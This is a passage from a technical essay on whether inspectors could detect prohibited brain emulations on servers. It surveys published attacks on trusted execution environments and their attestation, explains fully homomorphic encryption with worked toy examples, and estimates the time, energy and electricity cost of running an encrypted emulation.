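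An ordinary thief is unlikely to have a chip maker's help. A government running prohibited minds might, if it could compel the company to cooperate. Gloria Z discusses this danger for AI treaties and thinks that relying only on chip makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all based in the United States.

A host that makes its own chips may not need to compel anyone else to vouch falsely for them. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, and that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate. If a suspect host also made and certified the chips, the inspector would be relying on the suspect's word that its hardware was trustworthy.

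The chip also has to work as its maker claims. Gloria Z points out that users cannot see how companies design and manufacture these chips. Even if a company let an auditor into its factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

Chip makers also decide how long their attestation systems last. Intel's quoting enclave, which signs reports for TDX, runs on SGX. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server processors and plans improved attestation for TDX, but has not said when. An inspection system that relied on TDX attestation reports would have to change when they did.

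### A suspect with the machine in hand

Physical tampering matters more to an inspector than to a cloud tenant, because a suspect host controls the locks and cameras and can spend months tampering with its own machines.

Intel does not promise that its memory encryption will resist an attacker with physical access to the memory connection. It says the encryption gives limited confidentiality against such an attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD also excludes physical attacks from the threats that SEV-SNP covers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to these exclusions in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

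The makers have stated the limit openly, so a customer who reads the documents is warned. But Schneier's complaint is especially serious for an inspector, because the exclusion removes protection against the party she suspects.

Four findings from October 2025 to September 2026 affect how far she could rely on attestation:

- **TEE.fail, October 2025:** researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech used physical access to obtain secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys used for attestation, and both makers called the attack out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.
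- **The ETH Zurich finding, April 2026:** a host with administrator rights but no physical access could read and change protected memory on some AMD processors and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued firmware fixes.
- **Connection diversion, July 2026:** research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker able to redirect a connection could make a user verify a genuine server but send data to a compromised one, and an IETF group is adding formal verification to its standards, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.
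- **DDRop, September 2026:** researchers with control of a server's software and brief physical access defeated memory protection on Intel and AMD machines and forged attestation on Intel's TDX, and both makers said the attack fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The clinic would worry most about someone reading the patient's memory, but an inspector would worry more about forged reports, since a guilty host and tenant already know what they are running. Someone with a stolen attestation key could certify software that the machine had never loaded. A verifier can reject the key only after someone discovers the theft and the key's maker revokes it.

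Software fixes help with some of these problems. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version that verifiers should require for each affected processor family. AMD had released the fixes for its main server processors by December 2025, four months before it published the bulletin. Every verifier still has to update its rules, or it will continue to accept servers with the flaw.

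AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to fix TEE.fail. It does sometimes go beyond its stated promises, as in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers fixes for a different flaw that requires physical access, as an extra precaution. SC Media reports that no simple software patch can fix DDRop, because the weakness is in the hardware.

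Gloria Z thinks TEEs have many security problems but that these can be fixed. Years of testing could well make firmware more reliable. Her optimism is harder to justify for physical attacks, because chip makers have not yet promised to resist them and some repairs would require new hardware.

### Repairs that need new memory protection

SEV-SNP's table of page owners prevents a hypervisor from putting an old page back into a virtual machine, but it does not protect the contents of the memory chips from someone who can tamper with the hardware. To protect against such tampering, the processor needs a way to detect false or outdated data.

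A processor could store a tag beside each block of memory, calculated from the block's contents with a secret key. If someone altered the block, its tag would no longer match. This protects the memory's integrity, but it does not guarantee that the block is the latest version (its freshness), because someone could restore an old block together with its old tag.

The processor could check freshness by keeping a counter for each block and increasing it with every write. The counters would also need protection, but there would be too many to keep on the chip. The usual solution is to arrange them in a tree, where each group of counters helps protect a group below it and only the top is stored on the chip.

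One terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. If each node of the tree covered 64 nodes or blocks below it, the tree would need six levels. The processor can keep recently used nodes in its cache, but an emulation that accesses scattered memory addresses would often need nodes that aren't there.

*SecDDR* (2022) explains that memory protection slows programs because each memory access requires extra accesses for security data, and proposes a design with less overhead. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) say that current server chips omit freshness checks so that they can protect larger memories. An owner with 100 terabytes of synapse data would particularly want a design that provides freshness checks for a memory that large.

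Newer Intel server processors offer an optional mode with cryptographic integrity. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated two of their results only in Intel's default mode. The other results were not limited to that mode, so an inspector should not treat the optional mode as a complete fix.

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* similarly says that encryption without cryptographic integrity offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated use of one part of a memory chip changes data nearby. It adds that practical solutions need more research.

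### Enclosures, open designs and more than one maker

An inspector could also make tampering visible by sealing a server in an enclosure with sensors and returning to examine the seals. She would have to control the enclosure herself, because a suspect could replace its own seals. Sealing would also complicate routine repairs, since replacing a faulty memory module would mean breaking a seal and explaining why.

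Chip makers can build some of this protection into the chip. AMD has announced chips with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it. But TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that these are not server processors and that samples will not arrive until the second half of 2027. AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The sensors guard the chip, but a server's memory usually sits on separate modules.

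Open chip designs would make it easier to check what the hardware is supposed to do. Gloria Z points to three open-design projects, OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some of their designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. These projects concentrate on small security components, which are much simpler than a server processor. An inspector could check a published design for back doors, but she would still need evidence that the factory had followed it.

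Requiring keys from several makers would reduce the power of any one of them. An inspector might demand a report from the main processor and another from an independent security chip made by a company in a different country. A forger would then need to compromise both companies' keys or the chips that hold them. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust this way, though she considers trust in the makers' root keys an unsolved problem.

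The second signature helps only if the second chip can observe what it certifies. An Nvidia GPU, for example, can sign evidence about its own firmware but cannot confirm what an AMD processor loaded before the two began to communicate. If the security chip signs whatever measurement the main processor sends it, a false measurement from that processor can carry both signatures.

Physically unclonable functions could reduce chip makers' need to handle secret keys. They derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences that arise during manufacture, so the maker does not have to generate a key and put it into the chip. Someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips, and an inspector would have to trust that list.

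## How homomorphic encryption computes on data nobody present can read

A TEE has to keep a secret key inside the host's machine, so a suspect host with enough time and skill may be able to steal it. Under fully homomorphic encryption, the host computes directly on ciphertexts, so it never has the secret key.

An FHE scheme consists of four procedures, which *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) gives in their usual form. Setup generates a public key for encrypting, a secret key for decrypting and an evaluation key for computing. Enc encrypts a message and Dec decrypts a ciphertext. Eval takes the evaluation key, some ciphertexts and a circuit, which is a computation written out as a fixed network of elementary operations, and returns a new ciphertext. The scheme is correct if, with overwhelming probability,

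Dec(Eval(circuit, Enc(m₁), …, Enc(mₖ))) = circuit(m₁, …, mₖ)

In other words, computing on the ciphertexts and then decrypting gives the same answer as computing on the plain data. A useless scheme could also meet this condition if Eval just attached a description of the circuit to the ciphertexts and left the tenant to decrypt them and do the computation. Cryptographers therefore also want the scheme to be compact, meaning the size of the result doesn't depend on the size of the circuit.

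### Adding and multiplying encrypted bits

Van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, built a scheme from ordinary arithmetic. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the tenant picks a small random number r and a large random number q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, the tenant divides it by p, takes the remainder, and checks whether the remainder is even or odd:

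m = (c mod p) mod 2

Taking the remainder removes pq and leaves m + 2r. Since 2r is always even, the remainder is odd only if m is 1.

The table works through an example with p = 1001. A real key would have thousands of digits.

| Step | Ciphertext | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 (r = 3, q = 5) | 5,012 | 7 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 (r = 2, q = 7) | 7,012 | 5 | 1 |
| Add the two ciphertexts | 12,024 | 12 | 0 |
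| Multiply the two ciphertexts | 35,144,144 | 35 | 1 |
| Square that product | 1,235,110,857,492,736 | 224 | 0 (wrong) |

Adding the ciphertexts adds the hidden bits, except that 1 + 1 gives 0 because a single bit cannot hold a 2. Multiplying the ciphertexts multiplies the hidden bits. If both bits are 1, the sum is 0 and the product is 1. Using the product as the carried digit gives 10, which is two in binary, so the host has added one and one without knowing either number or the result.

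Addition and multiplication of bits, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any circuit. If the host could keep adding and multiplying encrypted bits, it could run any program on encrypted data, including a brain emulation. But this simple scheme soon fails, as the last row of the table shows.

### Why the noise is there, and how it spoils the result

Cryptographers call the remainder the noise, because most of it comes from the random number r. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. The product has a noise of 7 × 5 = 35, so its square should have a noise of 1,225. But this is larger than p, so dividing by p = 1001 leaves a remainder of 224. Subtracting the odd number 1001 has turned the odd number 1,225 into an even one, so the tenant reads 0 when the right answer is 1.

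Decryption is reliable only while the noise stays between −p/2 and p/2, because van Dijk and colleagues allow negative remainders and take the one closest to zero. With p = 1001, the noise has to stay between −500.5 and 500.5.

Without the noise, anyone could find the secret key, p. Encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, such as 5,005 and 7,007. Euclid's algorithm gives their greatest common divisor, 1,001, which is the key. With noise, the tenant might instead publish 5,011 and 7,011, whose greatest common divisor is 1.

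An attacker now has to find p from numbers that are only close to its multiples, which is called the approximate greatest common divisor problem. The problem is easy for numbers this small, and van Dijk and colleagues report that cryptographers widely believed such schemes were inherently insecure. Van Dijk and colleagues resisted the known attacks by making q enormous, which takes a lot of memory. If the scheme's security parameter is 80, their suggested sizes imply very roughly 400 megabytes for a single encrypted bit.

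The same idea gives a public key. The tenant publishes many encryptions of 0, for example 3,005 and 4,008. Anyone can then encrypt a 1 by adding it to a random selection of these numbers. If they select both of the numbers above, the total is 7,014, which leaves a remainder of 7 and so decrypts to 1.

### Gentry's way of resetting the noise

The tenant could remove the accumulated noise by decrypting the ciphertext and encrypting the bit again. But then the host would have to keep sending ciphertexts back, and the tenant would need their own secure computer, available at all times.

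In 2009 Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* introduced a method called bootstrapping, which lets the host do this job without learning the key.

1. The tenant encrypts the secret key and gives the host this encrypted copy.
2. The host writes the decryption procedure as a circuit. Its inputs are the worn-out ciphertext and the secret key.
3. The host runs that circuit homomorphically, using the encrypted copy of the key. The output is an encryption of whatever the decryption would have produced, which is the original bit.

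Decryption discards the old noise. Running the decryption circuit adds new noise, but the amount is about the same however noisy the old ciphertext was. Suppose bootstrapping always left a noise of 20 and the limit were 500.5. The host could multiply two refreshed ciphertexts, which would bring the noise to 400, then refresh the result and continue indefinitely. If bootstrapping left a noise of 25, one multiplication would bring it to 625 and the method would fail. A scheme must therefore be able to run its own decryption circuit and at least one further operation before the noise reaches the limit. Gentry calls such a scheme bootstrappable.

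The integer scheme does not quite qualify in its simple form, because dividing by p takes too many multiplications. Van Dijk and colleagues simplify the decryption circuit by publishing extra information about the key, which lets the host do part of the division beforehand.

If the tenant encrypts the secret key under itself, security depends on the assumption that the encrypted copy doesn't help an attacker. Gentry's method can avoid this assumption with a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the length of the chain then limits the length of the computation. An emulation meant to run for years would need either the assumption or a regular supply of new keys.

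### Learning with errors

Gentry observes in his 2014 survey, *Computing on the edge of chaos*, that the schemes of that time all took essentially the same noisy approach. The schemes now in wide use still do, but they use a problem called learning with errors (LWE) instead of the approximate divisor problem.

Imagine a secret list of numbers, s. An attacker sees many random lists a, and with each of them a number b, where

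b = a·s + e

Here a·s means multiplying each number in a by the matching number in s and adding the results, and e is a small random error. The problem is to find s. School algebra could find 600 unknowns from about 600 equations if there were no errors, but each step that eliminates an unknown also combines and enlarges the errors, which soon become too large to recover s this way.

The scheme TFHE hides a bit in such an equation. Its numbers are positions on a circle that runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so a sum that passes 0.5 continues from −0.5. Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Secure Platform*, give the formula as

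b = a·s + (2m − 1)/8 + e

The middle term is +1/8 if the bit is 1 and −1/8 if it is 0. In a toy example, the key s is (1, 0, 1), the random list a is (0.30, −0.12, 0.41) and the error is 0.01, so a·s is 0.71. To encrypt a 1, the tenant adds 0.125 and 0.01 to 0.71 and gets 0.845, which is −0.155 on the circle. The ciphertext is the list a and the number −0.155. To decrypt it, the tenant subtracts 0.71 from −0.155 and gets −0.865, which is 0.135 on the circle. Because this is positive, the bit is 1.

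The host can add and subtract these ciphertexts. If it subtracts two of them from 1/8, the hidden result, apart from the noise, is −1/8 when both bits are 1, 1/8 when only one is, and 3/8 when neither is. Only the first of these is negative, so the sign gives the logical operation NAND ("not both"). Bootstrapping then turns a negative result into a fresh encryption of 0 and a positive one into a fresh encryption of 1. Engineers can build any circuit from NAND gates alone.

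A large quantum computer could break most of today's public-key encryption, because Shor's quantum algorithm efficiently factors large numbers and finds discrete logarithms. LWE instead amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has found a quantum algorithm that does this efficiently, although there is no proof that one can't exist. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, therefore describes most FHE schemes as believed to be safe from quantum computers.

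### BGV, CKKS and TFHE

*The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) covers four widely used schemes: BGV, BFV, CKKS and TFHE. BGV and BFV are closely related. The scheme families differ mainly in the kind of data they handle.

| Scheme | Data | What it does well |
|---|---|---|
| BGV and BFV | Whole numbers, which wrap round at a fixed limit | Exact arithmetic on many numbers at once |
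| CKKS | Real or complex numbers | Approximate arithmetic on many numbers at once |
| TFHE | Bits or small whole numbers | Logic, comparisons and fast bootstrapping |

BGV, BFV and CKKS use a version of LWE that replaces lists of numbers with polynomials. One ciphertext can then hold many numbers, and a single operation acts on all of them. These schemes can run a circuit of limited depth without bootstrapping if the programmer knows the depth in advance.

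CKKS treats the noise as a rounding error in the last digits of the result. A simulated neuron's voltage is a real number, so CKKS might suit that part of an emulation. Small errors might not matter, since living neurons are noisy too, but nobody knows how the errors would build up over years.

TFHE would be well suited to computing whether a neuron fires. According to *Leuvenshtein* (2025), it can apply any lookup table to a ciphertext during bootstrapping without extra computation. The table could list whether the neuron fires at each possible voltage. TFHE bootstraps quickly for an FHE scheme, but Reyes Häusler, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor*, still describe computing with it as orders of magnitude slower than computing on plain data.

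### Programs that cannot choose what to skip

An ordinary program saves work by testing a condition and running only the instructions it needs. A host computing on ciphertexts can't do this because it cannot see whether the condition is true. It has to compute every possible outcome and then select the right one under encryption, as *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) explains. For a neuron, the rule would be

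new voltage = fires × reset voltage + (1 − fires) × decayed voltage

where the encrypted bit "fires" is 1 if the neuron fires. The host calculates both voltages every time. The same restriction applies to loops. A program cannot stop repeating a step when an encrypted value reaches some target, because the host would have to know that value.

Under fully homomorphic encryption, the host performs the same operations in the same order whatever the hidden data are. This closes the leak through memory access patterns that trusted execution environments leave open. It also means that the sequence of operations would be the same whether an emulated patient was being tortured or having a pleasant day.

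### Turning the program into hidden data

FHE hides the data, but not the circuit, from whoever runs the computation. If a tenant gives the host a circuit for emulating brains, the host cannot tell whose brain it is running, but it can see that it is running an emulator. An inspector who obtained the circuit could see that too.

The tenant can also hide the program by making the circuit a general-purpose processor. A processor is a network of logic gates, and the program it runs is a series of numbers in its memory. Matsuoka and colleagues built such a system with TFHE. Their best-performing processor has about 3,400 gates and uses two 512-byte memories, one for instructions and one for data.

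The tenant writes a program in C, compiles it, encrypts the instructions and the input, and sends them to the host. The host evaluates the whole processor circuit once to advance the encrypted program by one clock tick, then feeds the resulting ciphertexts back into the circuit for the next tick. After the number of ticks the tenant requested, the host returns the encrypted result. The fastest setup took about 0.8 seconds per tick.

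The host knows the following:

- the processor's circuit and the settings of the encryption scheme
- the size of each memory
- the number of ticks

The party running the circuit cannot read the instructions or the data. It also cannot tell which memory address the program is using, because the circuit processes the whole data memory at every tick.

The host cannot tell when the program has finished. In this system, a finished program jumps to its own address over and over, and those ticks look like any others to the host. The host could therefore keep running the machine for months after an emulation had ended. To prevent this, the result includes an encrypted flag that shows whether the program has finished. The tenant decrypts the flag and orders more ticks only if the program is still running.

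An inspector could judge the computation only by its size and duration. A machine with enough memory to represent a person's synapses might be running a stolen emulation, a climate model or a payroll program that uses little of that memory.

### Seizing the server

Police who seize a server that runs FHE get only ciphertexts and the evaluation key. Matsuoka and colleagues assume that the host can read the electrical signals between its processor's transistors, and the encryption is meant to protect the data even then. They estimate the security of their settings at 80 bits, meaning an attacker would need about 2⁸⁰ operations to break the encryption. Engineers now usually aim for 128 bits, so a careful tenant would choose stronger settings.

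The inspector cannot identify the ciphertext by its hash either. Encryption is random, so in the example above both 5,012 and 7,012 are encryptions of 1. Even if the police had the file that the thief stole and encrypted it themselves, their ciphertext would look nothing like the one on the server.

Seizing the server may still be worthwhile, because the police can store the ciphertexts and decrypt them if they later find the secret key. They could then read the machine's state at the time of the seizure. But the key would be easy to hide. In Matsuoka and colleagues' system it takes up about 24 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, whereas the evaluation key takes up about 2.7 gigabytes. The tenant could keep the secret key in another country or destroy it. If the tenant destroyed it, the host could still continue the computation, but nobody would ever be able to read it.

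### Asking a single question

An inspector might want the answer to only one question, such as whether the encrypted data include a human brain emulation. Suppose someone had written a circuit that answered this correctly with a 1 or a 0. The host could run it on the encrypted data, but the answer would also be encrypted. FHE gives the host no way to decrypt one chosen bit, because the same method would let the host decrypt every other bit.

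Some governments have hoped to use homomorphic encryption in a similar way, to search encrypted messages for illegal material. According to the Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), this hope is misplaced, partly because these systems are designed so that only the data's owner has the key to the results. In a server inspection, the suspect would hold that key, and a guilty tenant could decrypt a 1 and report a 0 unless the inspector also required a cryptographic proof that the answer was right.

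An innocent tenant would also have good reason to refuse. Matsuoka and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could replace the flag that shows whether the program has finished with, for example, part of the encrypted secret key, and learn that part from the tenant's answer. A clinic that agreed to decrypt single bits for an inspector would face the same danger, because it could not easily tell an honest question about its patient from an attempt to steal the key. Enough answers would expose the patient's whole mind.

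### Changing a computation without reading it

The schemes described here do not protect data from modification, although ACM Queue claims that FHE does. For example, the ciphertext 5,012 hides a 1. If the host adds 1, it gets 5,013, which leaves a remainder of 8 and decrypts to 0. The host knows it has flipped the bit, even though it does not know the bit's original value. The host can also replace the ciphertext with the plain number 1, which is a valid but unprotected encryption of 1. It can therefore overwrite any part of the hidden data with any value.

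How much control this gives the host depends on what it knows about the circuit. If the circuit was built as a brain emulator, the host might know which ciphertexts describe a given neuron, and could silence the neuron or make it fire. If the circuit is a general-purpose processor, the host would not know where the program keeps any particular piece of data, so most changes would just corrupt the program. If the program were a person, the host could injure or kill them without knowing that anyone was there.

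The host can also save all the ciphertexts and run them again later. SEV-SNP is designed to prevent such replays, but under FHE the host needs only the evaluation key to do this, and it already has that key. Two runs from the same saved state would go through identical steps unless someone gave them different inputs. A host could also run part of a person's life twice by accident, by restoring a backup after a power cut.

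An inspector might find some use for blind alteration. She could order the host to add a circuit that searches the hidden data for a prohibited mind and overwrites any such mind with zeros, even though nobody could see the result. But the circuit would have to recognise a mind in whatever format the tenant had chosen, and a tenant could defeat it by adding another layer of encryption inside the first. A mistake would erase a lawful patient without the inspector or the host knowing, so few courts would accept destroying a mind this way.

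Matsuoka and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the host is curious but follows the agreed procedure, and they do not claim to solve the problem of alteration. They suggest that a stronger form of encryption, combined with proofs that the host computed correctly, might protect a tenant against a dishonest host.

### Where the secret key is

Unlike a TEE, a server running FHE holds no secret key that an attacker in the building could steal, and the tenant does not have to trust AMD or Intel to keep the data secret. But FHE alone produces no measurement of the program and no signed report, so it gives an inspector even less evidence than remote attestation does.

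Anyone who wants to read the hidden mind's output needs the secret key. A thief who wants a stolen emulation to do useful work has to decrypt its answers, and a torturer who wants to watch has to decrypt what the victim says or does. The decryption happens on another machine, which has both the key and the decrypted data in memory. An inspector would do better to look for that machine than to study the server. But she would find no such machine if the tenant had started the emulation, wanted no answers and thrown away the key.

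## What it would cost to run a brain emulation under homomorphic encryption

Throwing away the key hides a mind only if the server can run that mind under encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) slows every operation enormously, and emulating a human brain takes a great many operations.

### What encryption costs today

TFHE, the scheme that works on single bits, needs a bootstrapping operation for nearly every logic gate. *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that this takes about 11 milliseconds per gate on one ordinary processor core, and that a program for classifying images can need 2.4 million gates. Running those gates one after another would take more than seven hours.

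GPUs are faster. In *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU*, Alves, Barbakadze and colleagues took 811 microseconds to bootstrap one encrypted bit on an Nvidia H100. Eight H100s, working on many bits at once, performed 224,450 bootstrappings a second. Zama, a company that develops FHE software, reports in *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* that eight H100s add two encrypted 64-bit numbers in 8.7 milliseconds and multiply them in 32 milliseconds. An ordinary processor core adds two unencrypted 64-bit numbers in under a nanosecond, so encrypted addition takes more than eight million times as long.

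CKKS does much better on neural networks, because one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared encrypted and unencrypted runs of three neural networks on a single Nvidia B200. One was ResNet-20, which classifies small images. The others were the language models BERT-Base and Llama3-8B, which each processed 128 tokens (words or parts of words).

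| Network | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | about 230 times |
| BERT-Base | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | about 5,700 times |
| Llama3-8B | 241 s | 0.02 s | about 12,000 times |

The small slowdown for ResNet-20 probably understates the overhead of FHE, since the unencrypted network is too small to use a B200 fully. The Llama figure has some independent support. On the older H100, Jayashankar and colleagues measured 370 seconds, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds with different software. The latter is a draft that leaves the score for the encrypted model's prediction quality blank, so its result is about speed only.

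Homomorphic encryption also increases memory use. Llama3-8B's eight billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, but 112 terabytes once prepared for use with CKKS. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed the prepared weights to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in them.

Several groups are designing chips specifically for FHE. Intel developed one called Heracles under DPRIVE, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, according to Intel's *Encrypted Computing*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Heracles performs seven basic FHE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor, while drawing up to 176 watts. These figures are Intel's own, and they don't measure the speedup for a whole program or compare Heracles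 with a GPU. *WHET* (2026) estimates that another proposed chip would run 12 to 15 times as fast as earlier FHE software on a B200 GPU.

### How much computing a brain needs

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, is the usual source for estimates of the arithmetic operations needed to emulate one second of brain activity. The estimates range from 10¹⁵ for a network of neuron groups to 10⁴³ for individual molecules. Nobody knows what level of biological detail is enough for an emulation, but three of the roadmap's levels make reasonable low, middle and high cases.

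- The low case needs 10¹⁵ operations. It treats the brain as 100 million groups of neurons, so it has no individual synapses and would be unlikely to preserve a particular person.
- The middle case needs 10¹⁸ operations. It models every neuron and synapse, with simple rules for when a neuron fires.
- The high case needs 10²² operations. It divides neurons into many small compartments and calculates the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second.

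The printed figure for the middle case, 10¹⁸ operations per second, doesn't match its inputs. A quadrillion connections, each updated 1,000 times a second at ten operations per update, would need 10¹⁹ operations per second. The printed figure is still usable for a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the number CerebroSim used.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the high case's level of detail is enough. A more recent survey by Zanichelli and colleagues finds that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. FHE would make these limits worse because it puts heavy demands on both.

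### From operations to days and megawatt-hours

The running time for one experienced second is

time = operations × slowdown ÷ unencrypted speed of the data centre

In the Llama test, each of the model's eight billion weights was used in one multiplication and one addition for each of the 128 tokens, for a total of about 2 × 10¹² operations. Without encryption, one B200 chip did them in 0.02 seconds, or about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

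| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per experienced second | 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ or 10²² | Guess |
| Speed of one B200 | 10¹⁴ per second | Calculated from a measurement |
| Slowdown from encryption | 12,000 | Measured, but on a language model |
| Size of the data centre | 100,000 B200s | Assumed |
| Power, including cooling | 2 kilowatts per chip | Assumed |

Such a data centre would draw 200 megawatts and, if all its chips worked together perfectly, perform 10¹⁹ unencrypted operations a second. In the middle case, one experienced second would take 10¹⁸ × 12,000 ÷ 10¹⁹ = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, and use 67 megawatt-hours. Without encryption, it would take a tenth of a second.

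In the low case, the emulation would run in nearly real time, taking 1.2 seconds and 67 kilowatt-hours to emulate one second of brain activity. In the high case, the same second would take 139 days and about 670 gigawatt-hours.

But these runs would hide less than a thief needs to hide. In the Llama test, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, and the encryption covers only the user's text and whatever the server calculates from it. The equivalent for a brain would encrypt the activity of the neurons but not the synapses, so police who seized the server would find the stolen brain file on it.

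The emulated person would also be unable to form lasting memories. In a living brain, activity changes the strength of synapses. If the activity is encrypted, a synapse's strength would become a ciphertext the first time it changed.

### Hiding whose brain it is

If the synapse strengths are encrypted, the server must multiply one ciphertext by another, which is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. Fan and colleagues' timings for one layer of Llama allow a rough estimate of the difference. About 28 billion multiplications of encrypted data by plain weights took 5.32 seconds, while about 134 million multiplications of encrypted data by encrypted data took 0.80 seconds, which is roughly 30 times as long per multiplication. The matrices in the two groups differ in size and layout, so the ratio for a brain emulation could be quite different.

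With this extra factor of 30, the costs per experienced second become:

| Case | Only neuron activity encrypted | Synapse strengths encrypted too |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 seconds, 67 kWh | 36 seconds, 2 MWh |
| Middle | 20 minutes, 67 MWh | 10 hours, 2 GWh |
| High | 139 days, 670 GWh | 11 years, 20 TWh |

At an assumed price of seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10-hour run would cost $140,000 in electricity for a single second of someone's life.

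The wiring would still be visible. An inspector with the original scan could compare its connections with those on the server and identify the victim, even if the thief had renumbered all the neurons.

A thief could disguise the wiring by adding false connections with an encrypted strength of zero. These would not affect the emulation, and the host could not tell them from real ones. With ten false connections for each real one, the middle case would take about 11 times as long, or 4.6 days per experienced second. An inspector might still recognise larger patterns, such as which regions have the most connections between them.

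Hiding the wiring completely is much harder. The server could send every signal through a network of switches with encrypted settings, which would hide which neuron each signal came from and went to. Sorting 100 trillion signals this way takes about 46 switches per signal, and each switch needs about four gates. At 1,000 steps per experienced second, each experienced second would require 1.8 × 10¹⁹ gates. At the rate that Alves and colleagues measured, 100,000 H100s would take about 200 years to compute that one second. A better method may exist, since nobody has had a reason to look for one.

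The encrypted general-purpose processor would also conceal that the program is an emulator, but it has to process its whole memory at every tick. With 100 terabytes of memory and just one gate per bit, a single tick would take 100,000 H100s more than three days. One experienced second would take 10¹⁷ ticks if the program visited each synapse once per step. Even better chips would not make the method feasible for a human brain.

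### Why the real cost is probably higher

Llama is unusually convenient to encrypt because its weights form dense blocks of numbers that fit neatly into CKKS ciphertexts. But a neuron connects to perhaps a thousand others out of 86 billion, in an irregular pattern, and CKKS has no direct way to pick out a single number from a ciphertext. The server has to rotate the whole ciphertext and multiply the unneeded numbers by zero. Nobody has measured how much computation this would add for a brain's wiring, but it could easily increase the total by another factor of ten or more.

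A brain emulation also has to finish one step before it can start the next. Language models have the same constraint when they write an answer one token at a time. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that working this way can leave much of the space in CKKS ciphertexts unused, and that operations other than addition and multiplication take more than 70 percent of the time. They sent some of those operations to TFHE, and their system ran 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the best system that used CKKS alone. An emulation could also combine the two schemes. Unused space would be less of a problem for it, because a ciphertext could hold the voltages of thousands of neurons.

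The wait between steps is short. If each of 1,000 steps needed one bootstrapping, the delays would add up to about 0.8 seconds with TFHE, at 811 microseconds each, or 7.5 seconds with CKKS, at the 7.5 milliseconds that Jayashankar and colleagues achieved on eight B200s. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) cites a preprint that claims less than 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. An encrypted emulation would therefore be slow mainly because of the amount of work in each step, which could be divided among more machines.

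The 100,000 chips would not share the work perfectly. In the Llama test, eight B200s were only 5.6 times as fast as one. Their memory might also be too small. At the settings that Jayashankar and colleagues used, a full-size ciphertext takes up about 720 bytes for each number in it, so 100 trillion encrypted synapse strengths would fill 72 petabytes. The chips have about 18 petabytes in total. Ciphertexts shrink as the server computes on them, and the host could store the smaller versions, but it would have to bootstrap them before using them again.

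### An emulation that runs a million times slower

The victim might not notice the slowdown, because if every neuron slows down equally, so do the person's thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a slower emulation can have an equally slow simulated environment, and that the computing power it needs falls in proportion. They also describe an unencrypted precedent from 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons on 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, a slowdown by a factor of 4.2 million. Like CerebroSim, his program did not store its connections, so it could not have run a scan of a real person.

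The middle case with encrypted synapse strengths would need about 3,600 B200s and 7 megawatts to run a million times slower than real time. A wealthy criminal could manage that, although most of the ciphertexts would have to be stored on disk. Slowing the emulation does not save electricity overall, since each second it experiences still takes about 2 gigawatt-hours.

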